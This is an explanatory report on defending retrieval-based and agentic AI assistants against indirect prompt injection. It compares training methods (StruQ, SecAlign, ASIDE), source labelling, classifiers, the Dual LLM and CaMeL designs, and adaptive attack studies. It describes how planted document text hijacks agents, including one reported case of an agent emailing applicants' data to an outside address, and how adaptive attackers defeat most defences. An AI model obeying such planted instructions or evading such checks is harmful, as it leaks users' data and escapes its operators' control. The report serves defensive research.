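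OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision updated the chain of command and changed the control of side effects from a root rule in the 2025 version to a user-level principle. The 2025 version lets users and developers explicitly override user-level rules. If that still holds, a user could now waive some of the model's caution about costly or irreversible actions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar overall in philosophy and practice.

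### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) offers a method for training a model towards a goal like the one in the Model Spec. It gives the model a structured query, with the instruction and the data in separate parts. A program in front of the model uses reserved delimiter tokens to mark where each part begins. The program also deletes those tokens from every document, so an attacker can't type one to close the data part and open a new instruction. It has to repeat the deletion until no delimiter is left, because removing one can join the characters on either side into another.

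StruQ starts with a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, and trains it to follow only those in the instruction part. Some of the training examples contain an extra instruction in the data part, and the correct answer ignores it. This rule is simpler than the instruction hierarchy, under which the model has to judge whether a low-ranking instruction fits a higher one. StruQ reports security against a wide range of human-written attacks, but only improved resistance to attacks optimised by a program.

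*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. To make each example, software takes an instruction and its data from an ordinary training set and adds a second, randomly chosen instruction to the data. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, the data specify a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the added instruction is to answer whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one answers the question about dinosaurs.

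In 90% of the examples, the software only adds the extra instruction to the data. In the other 10%, it also imitates delimiters to make it look as if the task has ended and a new one has begun. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, because it is already known which instruction the software added.

SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for teaching a model to favour one answer over another. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

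L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the whole input, including the added instruction.
- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
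- β controls how closely the model stays to the copy, with a higher value keeping it closer.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the Python function and halves the probability of the answer about dinosaurs. With β set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the expression in the outer brackets becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4. Since σ(log 4) is 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22.

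StruQ's fine-tuning only raises the probability of the right answer, whereas SecAlign's loss also rewards the model for making the wrong answer less likely. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign cut the success rate of both hand-written and optimised attacks to around zero in its own tests, but the paper then breaks defences of this type with attacks built around the model's architecture.

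The training examples are also much cruder than a good planted document. A question about dinosaurs has nothing to do with writing a Python function, so the model can learn to reject whatever looks out of place. The analyst's comment in Pai's experiment fit its context and contained no instruction. SecAlign's loss does not penalise a model for treating a false statement in the data as true.

### ASIDE

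A delimiter marks only the start of a document, and the model has to keep track of that, possibly over thousands of tokens. *ASIDE* marks every token instead. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Normally, the word "write" gets the same vector in the developer's instruction as in the supplier's note. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees, so the two vectors for "write" differ from the start.

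The rotation takes the vector's entries in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, if a token had the vector (4, 3) in an instruction, it would have the vector (−3, 4) in a document. Both vectors have length 5, but they are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. The software rotates the vector of every token in the data part, whatever the words are, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by changing the wording. Wallace and colleagues had suggested exploring a similar idea, using specialised embeddings for messages of different rank.

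The model still has to learn what the rotation means, and its later layers combine information from instructions and documents to answer the question. ASIDE gives the model a clearer signal than a delimiter does, but it can't force the model to act on that signal. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have.

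### Retrieved text in the wrong message

A company that rents a trained model gets the benefit only if its software puts retrieved text where the model has learned to distrust it. The joinery firm's software doesn't. It pastes the passages into the user's turn, below the employee's question, so the supplier's line about dates arrives with the employee's rank. The 2025 Model Spec gives an instruction in a retrieved passage these levels of authority, depending on where the software puts it:

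| Where the software puts the passage | Authority of an instruction in it |
|---|---|
| Developer message, as plain text | The developer's |
| User message, as plain text | The user's |
| Any message, in quotation marks, JSON or an untrusted_text block | None |
| Tool message | None |

The mistake is easy to make because the simplest way to build a summariser is to write "Summarize the following text" and paste the document after it. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and the document in the user message. That works for a program that only summarises. A drive assistant needs the user message for the employee's question, so it should pass documents as tool output or in a quoted block. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec may add to the confusion, since it describes the user role partly as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

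Pasting a passage into the system or developer message is worse. *When Context Gets Root* explains that training gives text under a privileged tag more influence, so the training that protects a well-built assistant helps the attacker when retrieved text is put under that tag. This can happen in stages. If an assistant saves a summary of the supplier's note to its memory, and the software adds saved memories to the system message the next day, the supplier's instruction has moved from the bottom of the hierarchy to near the top.

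OpenAI's models have a fallback for this error. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to work out where pasted outside text begins and ends, and to treat it as quoted. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary, but the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the last line as a request. This works best when the planted line is conspicuous, because a subtler one, such as a request to put the month first, could easily have come from the user.

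Moving the passages into a tool message takes little work, but developers should still test the result. Models learn to rely on tools for facts, so a model that ignores commands in a search result may accept false claims more readily when they appear there.

### Documents that the user wants followed

An employee of the joinery firm might ask the assistant to go through the handover checklist in the drive and do what it says. The checklist is retrieved text made up entirely of instructions, so a model that never follows instructions in retrieved text can't do the task. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list their blanket rule against following instructions from web pages and tools as something to refine.

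Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a coding assistant asked to add a feature should act in line with the project's README file, even if the user didn't mention it. More generally, the model should ignore instructions in tool output that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask first. It should also consider how much the user knows about and controls the source. For example, it should trust an instruction file in the project's folder more than a stray text file among the downloads, and it should not trust instructions from a random web page.

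One of OpenAI's examples resembles the checklist. A user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include, among ordinary policy updates, instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask for confirmation.

This example is easy because the planted steps contradict the purpose of a security page. In a harder case, the joinery firm's handover checklist might include a step to send the final drawings to the electrician, with an address that an attacker has replaced. That step belongs in the checklist, and the assistant can't tell from the text that the address is wrong. The firm needs to check the address against a source outside the document, such as its own list of contacts.

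A checklist can also contain text that the employee has never seen, as the skill in the Cowork attack did. The software could show the employee the extracted text exactly as the model would receive it, then move it into the user message once the employee approves. Hidden lines would become visible, and later edits would need new approval because the employee would have approved only the text shown. But people approve long texts without reading them, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly every request.

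Limiting what the assistant can do relies less on the employee's attention. OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope in a structured form that lists the tools the assistant may use, a deadline and a maximum cost. For the handover, the firm could let the assistant rename and move files within one folder but not share anything outside the company. If the software enforces these limits, the checklist can still guide the work but can't extend the assistant's permissions.

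The 2026 revision of the Model Spec relies more on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. This approach suits a checklist better than a blanket ban on following instructions in retrieved text, but it also gives an attacker a reason to write steps that look like what the employee intended.

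### What a lower success rate is worth

The case for training is strongest against attacks like Måløy's, which send nothing out that a check on web addresses could block. Training also protects customers who never clean or label a document, if their software uses the right message. Wallace and colleagues measured gains even on attacks left out of training, which suggests that models learn something more general than a list of suspicious phrases.

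Newer models also score higher than older ones on the tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measure how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes most of the rise to real improvement and a small part to judging older models by newer policies. But the tests cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each, so the rise is only indirect evidence of how models handle planted documents.

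CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the October revision of the guidelines. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the guidelines or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

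Critics such as David C and Willison can accept that training lowers the success rate of attacks and still object that it doesn't guarantee an attack will fail. SecAlign minimises an average loss over training examples, and a low average doesn't rule out an input on which the model fails badly. An attacker needs only one such input and can search for it. The Word attack, which worked again after an upgrade to a newer model, fits this argument.

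If a trained model obeyed a planted instruction in 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker gains nothing by resending a text that the model always ignores, but one who tests texts on their own account and finds one that works can send it to every target.

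Laboratories often publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and these results need the same care. A 1% attack success rate after one attempt means a much weaker defence than 1% after 100 attempts, or about 0.01% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The rate also depends on which attacks the laboratory used and whether other safeguards, such as a classifier, were switched on. Without these details, readers can't use two system cards to compare how well the models resist injection.

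A lower success rate can also increase total risk if it leads a company to give the assistant more power. Suppose training cuts the success rate from 10% to 1%, and the company responds by connecting tools that make a successful attack twenty times as damaging. The expected damage per attempted attack would then double.

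## Filtering documents and separating the model that reads them

A model can't follow a planted instruction that it never receives. The software that assembles the prompt can leave out passages that come from doubtful sources or look like attacks, or it can send documents to a separate model that has no tools. None of these measures requires training the main model.

### Selecting passages by their source

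The simplest rule excludes every file that someone outside the company has shared. At the joinery firm, this would keep out the supplier's request about dates, but the assistant could no longer use the supplier's note to find out when the worktop arrives. It would also lose access to customers' specifications and manufacturers' fitting instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation.

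A finer rule labels each chunk with who wrote the document and who could have edited it. Edit rights matter because a director's plan may contain a sentence from any of the forty people who can edit it. A cautious company would trust the plan only as much as its least trusted editor. But employees often ask about files that many people can edit, such as project plans and meeting notes.

*APPA* (2026) labels text with a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people allowed to read the text and t is its place on a scale of trust. If a source has no label, APPA records it as unknown instead of guessing. Many chunks in a company index would start out as unknown, because indexes often don't preserve authorship. A company loses the use of much of its archive if it distrusts all of these chunks, but trusting them gives attackers a reason to use routes that leave no record.

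When the model reads several passages together, any of them may affect its answer, so a strict system gives the whole set the trust level of its least trusted passage. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as U ⊔ T = U, meaning that untrusted (U) and trusted (T) data combine into untrusted data. They combine read permissions similarly. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read the price list, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read the contract, only Ben and Carl may read an answer that draws on both.

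*Agent libOS* (2026) keeps a passage's label even when the model appears not to have used it. This is cautious, but it makes low trust spread quickly. A label for outside text would spread the same way among Copilot's Word drafts. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

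The software also has to keep the label when the model rewrites the text. Agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, as *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out, so the software can't recover a passage's origin by searching for its words. It has to label everything the model writes after reading the passage, or the text will pass as an employee's own, as it did in Måløy's infected reports. Even a correct label shows only where a passage came from, not whether it is true or safe.

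### Scanning passages for attacks

A classifier scores the text of each passage, and the software flags passages that score above a threshold. Microsoft offers developers a classifier called Prompt Shields. The EchoLeak attack bypassed another classifier that Microsoft uses in Copilot. Google says that Gemini in Workspace warns users about malicious content and may leave it out of the answer. Sometimes Gemini leaves out all of the user's content, so one malicious message may prevent it from summarising the others. An attacker could in principle send an obvious injection to block a summary.

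Planted documents are probably rare in most drives, and this makes even a good classifier's alarms unreliable. Suppose an index holds 1,000,000 chunks, of which 10 are malicious. The classifier detects 90% of malicious chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious chunks | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 harmless chunks | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

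The probability that a flagged chunk is malicious is therefore 9 / (9 + 10,000), or about 0.09%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with flagged chunks. If an employee spends a minute reviewing each one, finding the nine malicious chunks takes about 167 hours. If the software automatically removes all flagged chunks, it stops nine of the ten attacks but also loses 1% of the company's text. An assistant that retrieves ten passages per question would then miss at least one of them for about 10% of questions. Some companies might accept that if the losses were spread evenly.

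The harmless documents that a filter blocks by mistake probably won't be evenly spread across subjects. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. They chose these texts to provoke mistakes, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday false alarms. But it suggests that a filter would block more of a company's guidance on phishing and passwords than of its holiday policy.

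The rarity of attacks causes the same problem for detectors that monitor an agent's behaviour for signs of hijacking. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that scored well overall at ranking attacks above harmless behaviour. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector produced about 12 false alerts for each true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

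A company can't simply choose the detector with the best published score either. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the output of an agent's tools, such as calendar entries and customer records, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers. For the detection rates below, Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of a benchmark's harmless texts. The last column gives false alarms at the default threshold on 7,504 harmless chunks of emails, web pages and software documentation:

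| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 9.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 1.1% |

Liu found that detectors worked on text that resembled their training data in form. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its 95.1%. Among outputs from an agent's tools, PIGuard gave its highest score to a harmless message confirming a new password. A company would need to test a detector on its own documents, and even a good result would apply only to attacks that weren't designed to evade that detector.

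Scanning fewer passages reduces false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. An assistant could similarly scan only text from outsiders. If 50,000 of the million chunks came from outside, including all ten malicious ones, false alarms would fall from about 10,000 to 500. But the scan would miss malicious text in internal reports like Måløy's.

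### A layered framework for retrieval chatbots

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues combined several of these measures in a three-layer framework that needs no changes to the model. The first layer compares the user's question with known attack phrases and runs a trained classifier on it. The second searches retrieved chunks for phrases typical of an attack, and removes any chunk that contains them or marks it as suspicious. It also tags every part of the prompt as system, retrieved or user text, and adds instructions for the model on which has priority. The third checks the answer for leaked system text, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's role.

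They tested the framework on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These are the average attack success rates:

| Layers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Question screening | 44.2% |
| Chunk scanning and tags | 51.8% |
| Answer checks | 38.6% |
| All three | 11.3% |

The framework added a median of 61 milliseconds per question. The layers' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, although Ahmed and colleagues say it is larger. By their own figures, the layers separately reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, but together they reduce it by 60.1. The layers do complement each other in another sense, because 11.3% of attacks succeed against all three, compared with about 17% if each layer stopped its usual share independently of the others.

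The results are weaker evidence about connected drives than the headline figure suggests. Only 100 of the 284 test attacks came through documents, and question screening can't affect those. The 4.8% false-positive rate covers harmless questions, so it doesn't show how often the chunk scanner removes harmless documents. It is also lower than the 5.1% rate for question screening alone, which is hard to explain because later layers can't release a question the first has blocked.

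A quarter of the 32 attacks that got through used implicit instructions in documents, such as a bracketed comment in an FAQ entry suggesting a different style of answer. The supplier's request about dates could pass the scanner this way too.

### One model to plan and another to read

Separating the model that reads documents from the model that calls tools doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models and an ordinary program, the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees a document. The quarantined model reads documents and has no tools.

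When an employee asks for a summary of an email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display VAR2. An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call another tool.

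Willison allowed one exception, in which the privileged model may see an answer if the controller can verify that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "complaint". He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it.

### CaMeL, step by step

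Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness in Willison's own design that they corrected. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly, but planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address.

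At the joinery firm, an employee might ask the assistant to send the Mill Lane drawings to the electrician named in the site notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = find_file("Mill Lane site notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the electrician's email address", notes)
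drawings = find_file("Mill Lane drawings")
send_file(drawings, recipient=address)
```

2. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, fetches the notes. It attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, recording where the notes came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return. Because the address comes from the notes, it inherits their tags.
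4. The interpreter fetches and tags the drawings.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the company's policy. The policy might allow the drawings to go only to a known contact or to someone who already has permission to read them. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to approve it.

If the notes contain a planted instruction to send out the whole drive, the privileged model never sees it, and the plan only includes a step for sending the drawings. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can return only an email address. If it returns the attacker's address, the tags show that the address came from the notes, and the policy check can stop the message.

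This protection depends on the policy. As Willison reports, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain it and that users tire of approving actions. If the electrician isn't yet in the firm's contacts, the employee also has to know whether the address is right.

### Security and completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, which tests agents on 97 tasks in simulated workplaces and services, with and without planted instructions. Two later tests support the claim about security, but in both, CaMeL completed fewer than half of its tasks without attacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 28.3%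 against an undefended agent. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 40.4% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 87.0%.

Both papers propose rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so these results may understate what a well-tuned version can do. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for systems of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They also object to the usual comparison, which requires the protected agent to work without human help but lets the undefended one take any action. A company that cared about security would make the undefended agent ask before each consequential action.

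Researchers have since found gaps in the protection and extended the design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each action only when it comes up, so it may stop a plan partway through. CaMeLoT rejects such a plan at the start and gives the privileged model feedback on what to repair. It considers more paths through a loop than the plan would take, so it can reject some safe plans.

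Another gap appears when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and the coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the summary as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

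Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is low because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit this gap, but an attacker who knows about it can. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

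*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a subtler gap in the tags. Suppose a plan sets a value to "late" if the notes mention a delay, and otherwise leaves it at "on time". A value left at "on time" has no tag from the notes, even though it reveals that they mention no delay. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values affected by such conditions.

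### What a planted document can still change

Separation guarantees that a document can't add a step to the plan, but the document can still determine the values that the plan uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that answers an email using private notes. The quarantined model follows instructions in the email and quotes the notes in its reply, and the plan sends the reply as intended. The paper proves that tags and a policy check make this example secure whatever the quarantined model does. But if the attacker can see the contents of a refused request, the refusal leaks information about the notes. Revealing only which tool the system blocked is harmless.

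Restricting who can receive a value does not ensure that the value is true. If a planted document makes the quarantined model report the wrong delivery date, the answer still goes to the right employee by an approved route. Måløy's hidden instruction to halve every figure could work in the same way, because the quarantined model would write the report the employee had asked for. If the system accepted only a date from the quarantined model, the value could not contain instructions, but it could still be wrong.

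False values can also affect which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker chooses among steps the plan already allows.

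### Requests that depend on what a document says

The main objection to separation is that the privileged model can't base a plan on a document it hasn't read. An employee who asks the assistant to work through the handover checklist wants the checklist to determine the steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) suggests that AgentDojo understates this kind of difficulty. On AgentDyn's more dynamic tasks, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each of the tested defences than with none, though with most of them it had completed more than half of the tasks on AgentDojo.

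The objection doesn't apply to every request. For example, to find the latest plan and summarise the next steps, the privileged model only needs to run a search, have the quarantined model write a summary and have it displayed. The summary may contain a planted instruction, but it goes to the employee's screen without passing through the privileged model. The software still has to keep malicious links and images off the screen, and *SPA* (2026) checks each item against a policy before displaying it.

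For requests that depend on a document, Foerster and colleagues have the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it expects to find. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The method preserved up to 57% of the performance of leading models without such protection. It works for predictable events, such as a login page or a missing file, but a checklist could contain almost any task.

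FIDES, another system built on the two-model design, lets the privileged model read a document and then restricts what the model can do next. This resembles Willison and Bista's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. The assistant could read the checklist and answer questions about it, but the employee would then have to approve each consequential action, so a checklist with ten such steps would require ten approvals.

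PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can instead ask the employee to endorse the whole document once. The assistant then treats the document as trusted and carries out all ten steps. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that needed approval before every consequential action completed 24.3%.

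No people took part in these tests, which assumed that people would approve every harmless action and stop every hostile one. Endorsement is also riskier than approving individual actions, because an employee who overlooks one planted line gives it the same authority as the rest of the checklist. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of an approval screen to future work.

Some researchers accept the loss instead. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that the patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The joinery firm could likewise build a handover tool with a fixed set of steps and let the checklist supply only names and dates. An employee would have to do any unusual step by hand.

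## Tests of the defences by attackers who know them

Most of the success rates given so far for defences come from fixed sets of attacks that researchers wrote in advance. A real attacker whose text fails can rewrite it and try again. Several teams have therefore tested defences with adaptive attacks, which people or programs revise to get past a particular defence.

### A contest on an email assistant

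The test closest to a connected mailbox is a public contest that Microsoft ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email to a simulated user, whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. To succeed, the email had to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for, with the right address and content.

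| Scenario | What the user asked for | Position of the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always second |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a project | In the prompt only if it was among the ten most relevant emails |
| 4 | Information about a quarterly budget | As in scenario 3, but the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email |

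The organisers tested four defences separately and then together: spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, a language model that judged whether an email contained an injection, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails. They ran each set-up on Phi-3-medium, an open model, and on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. This made 40 combinations of scenario, defence and model.

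Participants knew how the defences worked but not the exact delimiters, the system prompt or the name of the sending tool. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but the contest website showed them which stages each email had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

### Where the submissions failed

In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 emails reached the prompt. This says little about retrieval in a real mailbox, because two scenarios always included the planted email and participants knew the user's question in the other two. The later stages were harder:

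| Stage | Emails the detectors missed | Emails the detectors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the prompt | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the assistant call the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Also had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions passed every stage. Flagged emails were about seven times as likely as unflagged ones to make the assistant send the message the attacker wanted, which suggests that text able to control the model was also easier to detect. The detectors stopped roughly seven in eight of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded.

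The share of successful submissions depends heavily on how people chose to spend their attempts, since a team could send hundreds of exploratory emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The middle column below gives that share for scenario 4 with GPT-4o-mini. The last column covers all scenarios and only the teams that succeeded:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before the first success |
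|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judging model | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | not reported |

Combining the defences helped the most, but it also blocked more legitimate email. On 1,000 real business emails from the Enron collection, Prompt Shields flagged none and the judging model flagged 5%. All the detectors together flagged 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for a deployed product.

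Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4o-mini than on Phi-3, possibly because of GPT-4o-mini's training. Phi-3 with spotlighting resisted almost every attack in the scenarios with ten emails, but it may have done so because it couldn't understand the marked text, in which case it would also be useless as an email assistant.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and repeated only the first two scenarios. None of the 90,916 submissions succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is the contest's best evidence for using several defences together. However, the phase lasted only five weeks, and the organisers changed several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

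### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, covers 12 published defences. Ten concern prompt injection and two mainly concern jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a later version of SecAlign, compared with 2% in its developers' test, and every time against StruQ. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's request as an ordinary part of the user's task.

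The researchers warn against ranking all 12 defences, because they generally kept each original paper's own test. They did test seven of them on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with a program that could revise its text up to 800 times per scenario. These are the shares of scenarios in which an attack succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
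|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't be used to test the defences on that model. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless request and compares the tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about how the defence worked, and in 95% when it was given that information.

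The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. People did better partly because so many of them took part. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the program.

Most human submissions still failed, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting. But people broke every scenario in the contest, so a reader needs to know whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios.

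The study left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the plan before any model reads a document, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results are therefore evidence against marking, training and filtering, but are not evidence against separating the model that plans from the model that reads documents.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's attacks on successive versions of its own models. Google tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three programs that search for effective injections. In 16 of the 24 combinations, injections developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, and Google suspects that some defences gave the search program confusing feedback without making the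 model much safer. A thorough tester should therefore try both kinds of injection.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and ran 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when Google's programs searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5, the best one stole a passport number through a calendar invitation in 94.6% of test conversations, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.0. With an email instead of an invitation, the best rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. Google says it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if it had stopped at the first test.

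Testing a model on a fixed set of injections overstates how well it is protected. The injections in the set worked on earlier models, and a developer can train a new model to resist them and others like them. An attacker writes the next injection after that training ends, and can keep changing it until it works on the new model.

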